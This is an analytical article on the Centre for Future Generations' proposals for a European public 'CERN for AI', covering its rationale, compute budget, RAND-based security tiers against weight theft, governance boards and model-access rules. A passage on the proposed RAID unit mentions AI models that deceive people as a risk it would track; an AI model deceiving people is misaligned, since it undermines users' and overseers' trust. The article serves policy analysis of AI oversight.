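# The Centre for Future Generations' proposal for a European CERN for AI

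## Why the Centre for Future Generations proposed a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that works on the governance of new technologies. It published two reports, in September 2024 and January 2025, asking the European Union to build a public institution for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would work to make these models trustworthy, by which CFG means safe, reliable and secure, with developers the public can hold to account. CFG calls it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Several other groups had already used that name for rather different plans.

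### The think tank and its two reports

According to the Centre for Future Generations, technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot had the idea for the organisation in 2021 and opened its Brussels headquarters in 2023. They first called it the International Center for Future Generations, the name on the cover of the first report. It dropped "International" in late 2024 because, its communications chief said in *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, nobody can remember a four-letter initialism.

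CFG takes no primary funding from governments or companies. According to its *Funding principles*, its seed money came from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, through which Schuurman does some of his giving. The Powoki Foundation provides general support. CFG discloses that Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at EU level. None of this suggests a commercial stake in AI, but the reports are advocacy as well as research, written by people who want the EU to do more.

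Four people wrote the first one. Daan Juijn had worked on the EU's AI Act at the Dutch economics ministry, Bálint Pataki had been an assistant to Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, Alex Petropoulos had been a freelance journalist, and Max Reddel ran CFG's AI programme. David Janků joined them for the second. (CFG has since moved the programme into a separate foundation, Arq, which Reddel leads.)

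Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, made the case for the institution on 4 September 2024. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, followed with a design for it, probably published on about 28 January 2025. *Building CERN for AI* says that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a venture to put $100 billion into American data centres, "just a week before", and that announcement came on 21 January. The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives only the month of publication.

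### What the name borrows from CERN

Twelve European countries set up CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Physicists from around the world now run experiments there, and the World Wide Web began there. CERN is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants European governments to pool money for a technical project.

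The comparison with CERN does not settle what a CERN for AI would do, which causes much of the confusion around the phrase. CERN's stated mission is to provide accelerators to researchers. A literal equivalent would be a shared computing centre. The public would pay for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and scientists would use it for their own research on subjects such as proteins or the climate.

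CFG proposes a different kind of institution, one that would hire its own researchers, choose its own research programmes and be able to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It would own the weights of the models it trained, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model, so the institution would have to decide who gets them. A shared computing centre for scientists can mostly leave that decision to its users.

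In April 2024 the Commission's own scientific advisers recommended a European institute that stayed close to the idea of a shared facility. Spread over several sites, it would give scientists the computing power, data and expertise to use AI in research. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, has asked for something more centralised for most of a decade. Two of its board members, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, still want talent, infrastructure and long-term public money in a single research centre, according to the summary of their view in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). In July 2024 Andrea Renda of CEPS, another Brussels think tank, published a paper on the options for a large-scale European AI initiative.

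Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that previous proposals had "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". That is a fair description of what the scientific advisers proposed, but it is hard to reconcile with the first CFG report, in which they describe a growing number of experts calling for a large, concentrated effort to develop trustworthy AI, at prices from €25 billion to €110 billion. CFG mostly added detail: a costing, a list of necessary features and later an organisational design.

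### Von der Leyen's promise and the Draghi report

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had also proposed a similar idea before CFG's first report. In the political guidelines she presented on 18 July 2024, she promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". CFG's report came out seven weeks later, and CFG's *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) introduced the report as a way to make her proposal succeed. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), CFG takes credit for helping to get the idea onto the EU's agenda. CFG may well have helped to keep it there, but its report came too late to have prompted von der Leyen's promise.

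Von der Leyen's wording was also vague. The EU already has a European Research Council, which awards grants to scientists and runs no laboratories, so "research council" and "CERN" suggest different kinds of institution. Juijn and colleagues nonetheless thought the institution stood "on solid ground", because von der Leyen had a record of following through. That was optimistic, as the EU went on to build other things under the same slogan.

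Five days after CFG's first report, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a study of European competitiveness for the Commission. He blamed Europe's weak competitiveness on fragmented markets, scattered investment and a lack of venture capital. He noted that no EU company worth over €100 billion had been started from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion had. On AI, he warned that Europe risked being "totally dependent" on models from abroad. CFG's second report draws heavily on his study and takes from it the idea of organising research on the model of ARPA, the American defence agency.

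### CFG's diagnosis in 2024

Juijn and colleagues attributed Europe's trouble in AI to a lack of scale. They argued that compute had driven most of the recent progress. The largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. Europe had little of the hardware needed for this work. The supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's public computing body, held a total of about 32,000 AI chips, many of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

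The Centre calls this roughly a hundredfold difference. Microsoft has 56 times as many chips, and the rest is presumably an allowance for its chips being newer. The comparison is also uneven, because Microsoft rents its chips to customers around the world, including Europeans, while the EU figure leaves out every private data centre on the continent. The EU figure is a better guide to what a European researcher could get from public sources, although the real limit there was even tighter. Funding rules held any single EuroHPC machine to about 5,000 of Nvidia's next "superchips", at a time when Google had ordered 400,000.

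Europe's public funding for AI was small and scattered. The Commission had announced €800 million over three years for AI infrastructure, while Microsoft was spending roughly that much on data centres every four days, or $19 billion a quarter. Sixteen member states were sharing a budget of under €100 million to train models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since large multilingual models had repeatedly outperformed smaller ones made for a single language. Private investment did not make up the shortfall. San Francisco alone drew 17% of the world's venture capital for AI, more than twice the share of the whole EU.

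The evidence that researchers were leaving is weaker. Europe produced 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, and the United States 18%. Of the researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71% still worked there and a little over 13% had gone to the US, which is a steady loss but hardly an exodus. The authors have no figure for the very best researchers, but suspect that they leave more often because companies such as Google DeepMind offer them millions of dollars in shares.

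These figures are all out of date, and the EU has since announced far larger data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues had also shifted their position slightly by January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources, had just had a striking success, which they took as a sign that the richest player need not win. This was encouraging for a newcomer, but it also weakened the link between chips and results on which the 2024 diagnosis depended. They still kept the budget at €30–35 billion.

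### Economy, security and democratic control

The economic case for Europe making its own models rather than buying them is that AI may be a winner-takes-most market. If so, most of the profit will go to the companies with the leading models, and their European customers will have little defence against price rises. Juijn and colleagues also expect spillovers, and cite the web as an example of what a public laboratory can produce. The example is awkward because the web came from CERN, a European laboratory, and they acknowledge that the benefits of the internet largely went elsewhere. For the profits to stay in Europe, European companies would have to turn the research into products, which is why Juijn and colleagues want companies involved from the start.

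Petropoulos and colleagues also argue that many European firms hold back from adopting AI because they lack systems they can trust. European firms lag American ones in AI adoption by 40% to 70%. The paper cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, but this is a correlation, and firms may come to trust AI because they already use it.

The security case has two parts. First, if hospitals, power grids and armies come to depend on AI, whoever supplies the models has leverage over them. Juijn and colleagues compare this with the dispute over Huawei's equipment in 5G networks. Second, hostile states and criminals will use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. Europe would need defensive tools, which Juijn and colleagues doubt will appear unless somebody deliberately builds them.

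The argument from democratic control begins with how few companies decide the direction of AI and how those companies had behaved. OpenAI had promised computing power to a team working on the safety of future systems, did not deliver it, and disbanded the team. It had also tied departing employees' shares to agreements not to criticise the company. Google DeepMind admitted that its security could not stop a state from stealing its models' weights. CFG believes a public institution could put research ahead of profit and open more of its work to scrutiny. Juijn and colleagues grant that governments often fail to serve the common good. They say less about the risks of speed, although they blame a race between companies for the corners cut on safety and then tell the EU that this may be its last chance to catch up. Staff at an institution founded on that warning would feel some of the same pressure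 to move quickly.

CFG does not think that regulation, where the EU is strongest, is enough on its own. A foreign developer can avoid most EU rules by staying out of the European market, and criminals can still use its model against European targets. Legislation is also slow. Work on the AI Act began in 2020, and some of its requirements for high-risk systems were not due to apply until 2027. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the seven-year lag overstates the delay. The argument about foreign developers is stronger, although a European laboratory would have no power over them either. It could provide defensive tools and first-hand knowledge of how the most capable models behave, which would also help regulators.

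### Could Europe lose access to foreign models?

Juijn and colleagues warned that the EU "could lose access to foreign advanced AI models completely", and likened this to losing electricity in the twentieth century. They had little evidence in 2024 beyond Apple and Meta's decisions to keep some AI products out of the EU.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States". It included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so it switched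 off both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls this a de facto global shutdown.

European users lost access, along with everybody else. About two weeks later, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", as Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

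This partly bears out the prediction. The cut-off lasted under three weeks and covered two models from one company, so it was far less serious than losing electricity. The cause also differed from CFG's examples, since no company was avoiding EU rules. A US official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of failed talks with Anthropic. But Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, and a company that could check nationality would have cut off only foreigners. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the episode as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

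The shutdown worked because customers reached the models over the internet while Anthropic kept the weights. A European institution with its own weights could have kept running its models, as could anyone using a model whose developer had published the weights for download. Juijn and colleagues accept that such downloadable models would resolve many of the worries about dependence. The case for spending €30 billion therefore rests on whether the models that Europe can download, or buy from its own companies, are good enough for what it needs. CFG's institution would still depend on the US government, because the plan relies on 200,000 Nvidia superchips and the US already uses export controls to decide which countries may buy advanced chips.

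## The 2024 report: research, computing power, security and cost

Juijn and colleagues wanted Europe to use different methods from OpenAI and Google. Those companies had more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential improvements to their algorithms, so a latecomer that copied them would probably stay behind. The institution would run three to ten research programmes side by side, each testing an approach to trustworthy AI that companies were neglecting. Its leaders would divide the compute among the programmes.

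### Neglected approaches to trustworthy AI

Nobody yet knows how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, and any single approach may well fail. CFG argues that companies avoid risky research and mostly copy one another, so they could all fail for the same reason. A public institution could accept several failed programmes as long as one succeeded.

CFG left the choice of programmes to the institution's future leaders, but gave four examples:

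- Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit logical rules, to make their reasoning more rigorous.
- Provably safe design aims for a mathematical guarantee that a system cannot act outside the limits its makers specify.
- Bounded systems would mimic human reasoning, so that people could better predict what they do.
- Mechanistic interpretability searches a trained model for the internal patterns behind its behaviour, which researchers can then alter.

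Some of this work was less neglected than it would need to be for CFG's argument to hold. CFG's example of a neurosymbolic system is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2. Its example of interpretability is a version of Claude that Anthropic altered to keep steering conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Both come from companies that CFG accuses of herd behaviour. Provably safe design was more neglected, although ARIA, a British public agency for high-risk research, had already put £59 million into it.

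The institution could also train large models like the ones already on the market. CFG thinks these models could serve as parts of other systems, earn money and give staff practice with large hardware projects. But they would use chips that the research programmes need, and it is hard to deny chips to a model with paying customers. Juijn and colleagues warn the institution not to lose track of its main goal.

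### Chips on a few campuses, researchers in one city

CFG estimated that the institution would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, to match the leading companies by 2026. OpenAI and xAI expected to have campuses of 100,000 superchips by 2025.

CFG wants so many chips for three reasons. Models tend to improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data, a pattern researchers have found in many kinds of system. Compute also attracts researchers, many of whom left universities because they could not test their ideas at scale. And parallel programmes need more chips than a single programme. The scaling argument is weakest for the least conventional research, since more chips do not necessarily make it easier to prove that a system is safe.

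The superchips would be housed on one to five campuses. Training a large model means splitting the calculation among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the chips are far apart or the connections are slow, they spend more time waiting for one another. CFG therefore rejects the politically easier option of giving every member state a share. It says that even with five campuses of 40,000 superchips each, every campus could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing.

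Researchers would work in a single hub, because good ones are scarce and learn from each other. CFG cites a study that found 55% of top AI talent in two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom. CFG says the hub should be in a lively, well-connected city that already has AI researchers. The computers could be elsewhere, since they need space and a steady supply of clean power. American companies make the same split, with many researchers in California and data centres in Arizona. CFG accepts that a decentralised institution might be more diverse and more willing to experiment, but thinks the shortage of talent outweighs this.

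The European CERN for AI would start by hiring well-known scientists, since others follow them. The British and American AI safety institutes did this when they hired Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. The head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company, because few people elsewhere have built anything of this size.

### The budget

The range of €30–35 billion is based on an estimate of €31.5 billion. That is about €10.5 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of the annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The assumptions Juijn and colleagues list in a footnote do not quite match the results in their chart.

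| Item | Assumptions | Result | CFG's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 × €65,000 | €13.0bn | €13bn |
| Interconnect | 28% + 15% of the superchip cost | €5.6bn | €5bn |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 MW × €14m | €6.6bn | €6.5bn |
| Staff | 3,000 × €500,000 × 3 years | €4.5bn | €4.5bn |
| Energy | 470 MW × 80% × 1.25 × 3 years × €0.07/kWh | €0.9bn | €1.5bn |
| Other operations | Lump sum | €1.0bn | €1bn |
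| Total (before rounding) | | €31.5bn | €31.5bn |

The percentages give €0.6 billion more than the chart for interconnect, the cables and switches that join the chips, and about €0.6 billion less for energy. A data centre uses more power than its computers do, mainly for cooling, and CFG assumes 1.25 times as much. With the computers running at 80% of capacity, these two factors cancel out, so the sites would draw 470 MW around the clock. Over three years they would use 12.4 billion kWh, which costs €0.9 billion at €0.07 per kWh. The chart's €1.5 billion would fit a price of about €0.12 per kWh.

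Neither gap affects the plan much. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than 3% to the total. The price of chips matters far more, because CFG calculates interconnect as a percentage of it. If Nvidia charged 20% more, the total would rise by €3.7 billion, to more than €35 billion.

The timetable is a bigger problem. CFG budgets for three full years of staff and power, as if the campuses were ready on the first day. But the campuses would take time to build, so the institution would either get less than three years of use from its chips or need money for longer. The budget also has no separate line for security or for replacing old chips.

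### Does only a very large investment pay off?

Juijn and colleagues call large-scale investment "the conservative option". They argue that a small project would produce an inferior model, which hardly anyone would use in a winner-takes-most market. They illustrate this with a curve that shows the institution earning a positive return only if its budget is large. The numbers on the curve are labelled as illustrative, so it adds no evidence for the argument.

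The argument is plausible for a commercial chatbot but fits the research programmes poorly, because a good method for checking or controlling a model would be useful to every developer, even if the institution's own model ranked tenth. This is a serious gap in the argument, since CFG makes trustworthy AI the main goal.

Based on CFG's figures, the institution could also start with a single campus of 40,000 superchips, if that is enough to train a model at the companies' scale. The hardware and buildings would cost about €5 billion. With the full staff and other operating costs, the total would be nearly €11 billion over three years. The institution could then add campuses if the results justified them. With only one campus, it would have to run some programmes one after another, which CFG considers too slow for Europe to catch up.

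DeepSeek's success on modest resources also counts against the claim. Petropoulos and colleagues took it as a sign that progress depended less on imitating ever more human data and more on reinforcement learning, in which a trained model improves by trial and error, and on giving models more time to work on an answer. Anthropic's later data support part of this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

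The same disclosure weakens the case for 200,000 superchips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. In 2024, CFG wrote that a planned American cluster could train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by about 2030. GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much.

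CFG says the cluster used to train GPT-4 was equivalent to 2,000–5,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Performing ten times as many operations in the same time would take 20,000–50,000 of these chips, and a single campus in CFG's plan would hold 80,000.

But a European newcomer could not count on being as efficient. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic does not share all its methods. It also said only that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so its largest models may have used more.

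Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports his view. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The total budget of CFG's institution would be roughly that much per year. Some of Anthropic's spending presumably goes to serving customers, but developers also need chips to find better algorithms.

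In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) describes researchers thinking of ideas and using compute to find out which ones are good. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the compute for experiments, with the same researchers, would speed up progress by about 37%. This supports CFG's view that researchers need plenty of chips. But the formula is an assumption, and in it the returns to compute diminish from the start, with no minimum below which the money is wasted.

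Juijn and colleagues also warned that catching up would get more expensive the longer the EU waited. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. If that is even roughly right, matching today's models will soon be cheap, but catching up with the newest models may still get more expensive because the leading developers keep improving them.

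Small projects may miss some of these savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the gains in efficiency to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. This counts against very small projects. But the 2025 study's frontier was only 2×10²³ operations, one five-hundredth of 10²⁶, so an institution much smaller than the one CFG proposes could capture these gains.

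All this supports building a substantial cluster, but not the claim that spending much less than €30 billion would be a waste. CFG argues that if the institution failed, it could rent out its chips and recover most of the infrastructure cost. That would work if the institution failed through its own mistakes while demand for chips stayed high. If AI turned out to need fewer chips, or the market collapsed, rents would fall just when the institution needed the income. Renting out the chips also would not recover the €4.5 billion for staff.

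### Two tiers of security

A laboratory with valuable models would attract thieves. CFG took its security scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights. RAND identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribery to exploiting unknown software flaws, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level (SL) should stop the matching class of attacker. The costs below are CFG's rough figures.

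| Level | Attacks it should stop | Cost of attack | Place in CFG's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | Lower tier |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | $10,000 | Lower tier |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper tier |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | Upper tier |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | $1 billion | Possible later |

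Most research would happen in the lower tier, where companies could take part as partners. The upper tier would hold models that exceeded set risk thresholds, along with sensitive work on tools such as automated cyberdefence. Model weights in this tier would need SL3 protection immediately, with central storage, guarded data centres and strict limits on employee access. Staff would face SL4 measures, including occasional integrity tests.

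CFG puts interpretability research in the lower tier, but this may not work for the most capable models. Researchers who study a model's internal patterns usually need access to its weights, and the weights of the most capable models would be in the upper tier. Much of the institution's most important safety research would then have to happen there.

The upper tier would also include a unit called RAID, for Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure. RAID would test frontier models, collect reports of AI threats from companies and others, and warn the relevant national authorities. It would also coordinate the disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are abilities with both useful and harmful uses, such as finding software flaws. For instance, RAID would pass a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it would remain responsible for problems specific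 to AI, such as models that deceive people.

CFG wants RAID to be independent of regulators, so that companies can report problems without fear of punishment. Companies might still hesitate, because RAID would belong to an institution that trains and sells competing models. A separate body would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would lack easy access to the institution's researchers and chips.

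### Security against the most capable states

SL4 is, by definition, not enough to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. CFG expected a multi-billion-euro institution to face attackers of the third and fourth classes at first, and would add SL5 or a third tier as its models became more valuable. RAND partly supports this, since even the most advanced states rarely mount their most expensive operations. But CFG also argues that advanced AI will shape Europe's economy and security for decades. If so, a rival state could easily decide that a €30 billion laboratory was worth a $1 billion operation.

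RAND gives several reasons to think such estimates understate the threat. States reuse their tools, so another attack costs them much less than developing the tools did. Advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Well-funded organisations, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered serious breaches.

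Under CFG's plan, the institution would sell API access, letting customers use its models over the internet while it keeps the weights. This would make the weights harder to protect because, as RAND points out, a developer cannot fully isolate a model that customers need to reach online.

Algorithms are even harder to protect. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can give some of them away in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. CFG would protect them at SL3, which is below the level meant to stop routine state operations. SL3 is too low if better algorithms explain most of Anthropic's recent progress. The single hub adds to the problem, because CFG wants researchers there to share ideas freely.

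In 2024 SL5 was more a goal than something an institution could buy. The first detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, has called for a national effort to reach that level in the United States. Nevo also expects AI to make weaker attackers more dangerous. Improving security after a theft would not recover stolen weights, so it would be safer for CFG's institution to design at least one campus for SL5 from the start.

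## The 2025 blueprint: control of the institution and access to its models

In 2024 CFG put off deciding who would appoint the institution's leaders, how national governments would share control, and what legal form to use. Petropoulos and colleagues answered these questions in January 2025, after five months of work. They call their design a starting point and describe much of it as what the institution "could" do. They are specific about the boards but much vaguer about when a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

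### Two tracks for research

CFG would model the institution on ARPA, the American defence agency (now DARPA) that built the forerunner of the internet. Agencies of this type hire programme directors with ambitious ideas and let them award grants, set challenges and choose partners with little bureaucracy. Each programme ends after five to seven years. CFG thinks such an agency suits AI better than universities, which reward publications and keep disciplines apart, or European companies, which tend to prefer small improvements to risky research.

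There is little evidence yet that the DARPA model works in Europe. ARIA, the British version, dates from 2023, and Germany's SPRIN-D gained similar freedom only in December 2023. CFG accepts that it is too early to judge either. DARPA also has far more money than the EU's main fund for early-stage technology, with $4.1 billion a year against the fund's €256 million in 2024.

New directors would first have to pass a three-month trial. During it, each would work with a panel of independent experts to settle the programme's strategy, resources, measures of success and checkpoints. The panel would then recommend whether to go ahead, and the institution's leadership would decide.

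Approved programmes would follow one of two tracks. In the ARPA-style track, the director would coordinate universities, companies and research institutes across Europe. In the other, in-house teams would handle sensitive work and projects that need the same people to work closely together for years, such as training a large model. Nearly all programmes in the upper security tier would be in-house.

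The ARPA-style track partly departs from the 2024 plan for a single research hub by spreading programmes across Europe. This gives more governments a reason to pay, but fewer researchers would work side by side. To keep the programmes connected, CFG would hire "systems engineers" to follow all the research and look for uses for it. DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017.

The programmes would cover foundational research, scaling, applications and hardware. CFG would reserve at least 25% of compute and staff spending for foundational research, such as interpretability and mathematical guarantees, because it expects spending to shift towards quick results otherwise. An equal split between the four areas would give foundational research the same 25%, so the minimum is low for an institution whose main purpose is to make AI trustworthy. The scaling programmes would also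 build trustworthy methods into large models, so the total share spent on trustworthiness could be higher, though the rule doesn't require it.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the institution would be worthwhile even if only 10% of its programmes met their goals. The 2024 plan had three to ten programmes. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them failed would be 35% with ten programmes and 73% with three. The institution would therefore need many more programmes or a much higher chance of success for each one.

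### Who decides what

| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, and possibly one from the European Commission | Appoints and can replace the Executive Director; appoints the first members of both expert boards; sets membership terms; approves major decisions on scaling and release |
| Executive Director | One person, with four other directors | Runs the institution; appoints and dismisses the other directors |
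| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | Audits strategy; drafts the Responsible Governance Plan; advises on the first choice of programmes |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | Recommends when to scale up or release models; helps to write the Safety and Security Framework and audits its use |

Votes on the Member Representative Board would be weighted partly by how much each country invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG leaves the exact numbers to the founding members. The Commission's representative could break ties, but this would matter only for minor decisions, since a tied vote falls short of a supermajority. Companies could advise the institution but would have no vote, even if they helped fund it.

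CFG prefers politicians to scientists, executives or EU officials because it expects governments to try to influence the institution anyway, and would rather they did so openly than through back channels to a supposedly neutral board. But it warns that political interference has harmed the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council, and that countries with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries.

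To prevent favouritism, the blueprint would limit the board to high-level strategy, as at the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets the direction and a Director General runs the agency. The agency is an odd model for this, because it deliberately places contracts in member countries roughly in proportion to what they pay. It is also hard to keep politicians out of daily management if they can dismiss the Executive Director. An Executive Director who wanted to keep the job would hesitate to cancel a failing programme in a country with many votes.

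The case for political control is strongest for decisions about releasing dangerous models, because governments would have to deal with the consequences and voters can remove governments. The case for political control over the choice of research is much weaker. A fixed term for the Executive Director, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would protect that choice better than a general promise of restraint by governments.

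The Scaling and Deployment Board, one of the expert boards, would partly be auditing itself. It would help write the Safety and Security Framework, share responsibility with the Director of Security for following it from day to day, and then audit whether the institution had followed it.

The Responsible Governance Plan would set out in advance how the institution's rules should change as AI became more powerful. For instance, a model with extreme dual-use capabilities might trigger wider security clearances or an extra check on releases. This is sensible, since a crisis is a bad time to design new rules. But CFG is inconsistent about who would approve the plan. In one passage the Member Representative Board has the final say, while in another the Executive Director must also agree. If the director's agreement were required, the director could block new limits on their own power.

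CFG also proposes publishing parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits, protecting whistleblowers and disclosing what the institution's models can do, including models still in training. A programme could be closed if its staff hid information without a clear security reason.

### Members, money and legal form

The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. CFG chose the last three partly because London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research. Full members would have votes and access to the upper tier. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive work. A country that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes or its membership.

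Under CFG's proposal, members might also have to respect democracy and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. The proposal does not explain what would happen if an EU country failed to meet these standards, although such a failure would be awkward for a body set up under EU law.

Most of the initial money would come from the EU budget, national governments and companies such as data centre operators. In discussing these sources, CFG doesn't say how much each should pay. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues called it unrealistic simply to move such a large sum within the EU budget. They considered joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or pooling money from the EU, governments and companies. The institution could later earn money by licensing models, renting out spare chips and letting companies fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.

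CFG says the initial three-year budget would support the first round of programmes, but these would run for five to seven years and be only about half finished when the money ran out. The institution would also soon have to replace its chips, which last only about four years. CFG acknowledges that the institution needs long-term commitments, and points out that countries joining the original CERN commit to at least seven years.

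Juijn and colleagues suggested sharing the benefits through a shareholder system that would favour smaller countries but still encourage larger ones to invest more. These aims conflict, because any profit a small country receives beyond its share comes from a larger investor, and CFG offers no formula for dividing the profits. The institution could also reinvest them in research, which would avoid the dispute over how to divide them.

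To choose a legal form, CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing bodies. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can accept public and private money, sell products, share profits with its members and include countries outside the EU. A new treaty organisation like CERN could take years to establish.

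EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking that was running 10 months after it was proposed, but it then struggled to hire. EU auditors cited by CFG found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, whereas CFG's institution would need about 3,000. EuroHPC attributed the shortage to its small administrative team and the difficulty of finding specialists. CFG also blames restrictive employment conditions, which it says EuroHPC accepted voluntarily. But EuroHPC's founding regulation applies the EU's ordinary staff rules, so CFG would need EU governments to agree to an exemption. Without one, the institution could hardly pay the average of €500,000 per employee that CFG budgets for.

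### From three scenarios to an access ladder

In 2024 CFG's plans for open release depended largely on what other developers did. Juijn and colleagues described three scenarios:

- **Open models keep up.** If companies published models as good as the best closed ones, the institution would mostly build on those. It would train its own from scratch mainly to test neglected approaches.
- **Open models become dangerous.** If there were evidence that the next generation could help someone design a biological weapon, for instance, CFG would want restrictions on open release. The institution would then have to train its own closed models in the upper tier.
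- **A mixture.** The institution would start with open models and move its most capable work into the upper tier as dual-use capabilities appeared.

CFG thought the models of 2024 were probably safe to publish. A US government review had just found too little evidence to justify substantial restrictions. Relying on other developers' open models still carried a risk, because Meta had already restricted its licence for Llama 3.1 in the EU.

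The 2025 blueprint proposes three levels of access to the institution's own models. Petropoulos and colleagues based these on Seger, Dreksler and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report on the risks and benefits of publishing models and alternative ways to achieve the same aims. The institution would begin with open release, so that start-ups could build on models they could not afford to train. If a model was too risky to publish, approved companies could get its weights in exchange for funding research, and sell products based on it. For models with "extreme security concerns", the institution would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

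A model would move up this ladder as it became more capable in areas such as cyberattacks and synthetic biology. CFG sets no numerical threshold for either step. The Safety and Security Framework would define the thresholds, drawing on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leadership and the Scaling and Deployment Board would draft the framework, and the Member Representative Board would approve it.

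The 2024 report would put a model in the upper tier once it reached roughly the level that OpenAI calls "High" risk or Anthropic calls ASL-3. Releasing such a model openly would defeat the purpose of the tier, which is to keep the weights secret. This threshold doesn't determine whether the institution should license the weights or keep them to itself.

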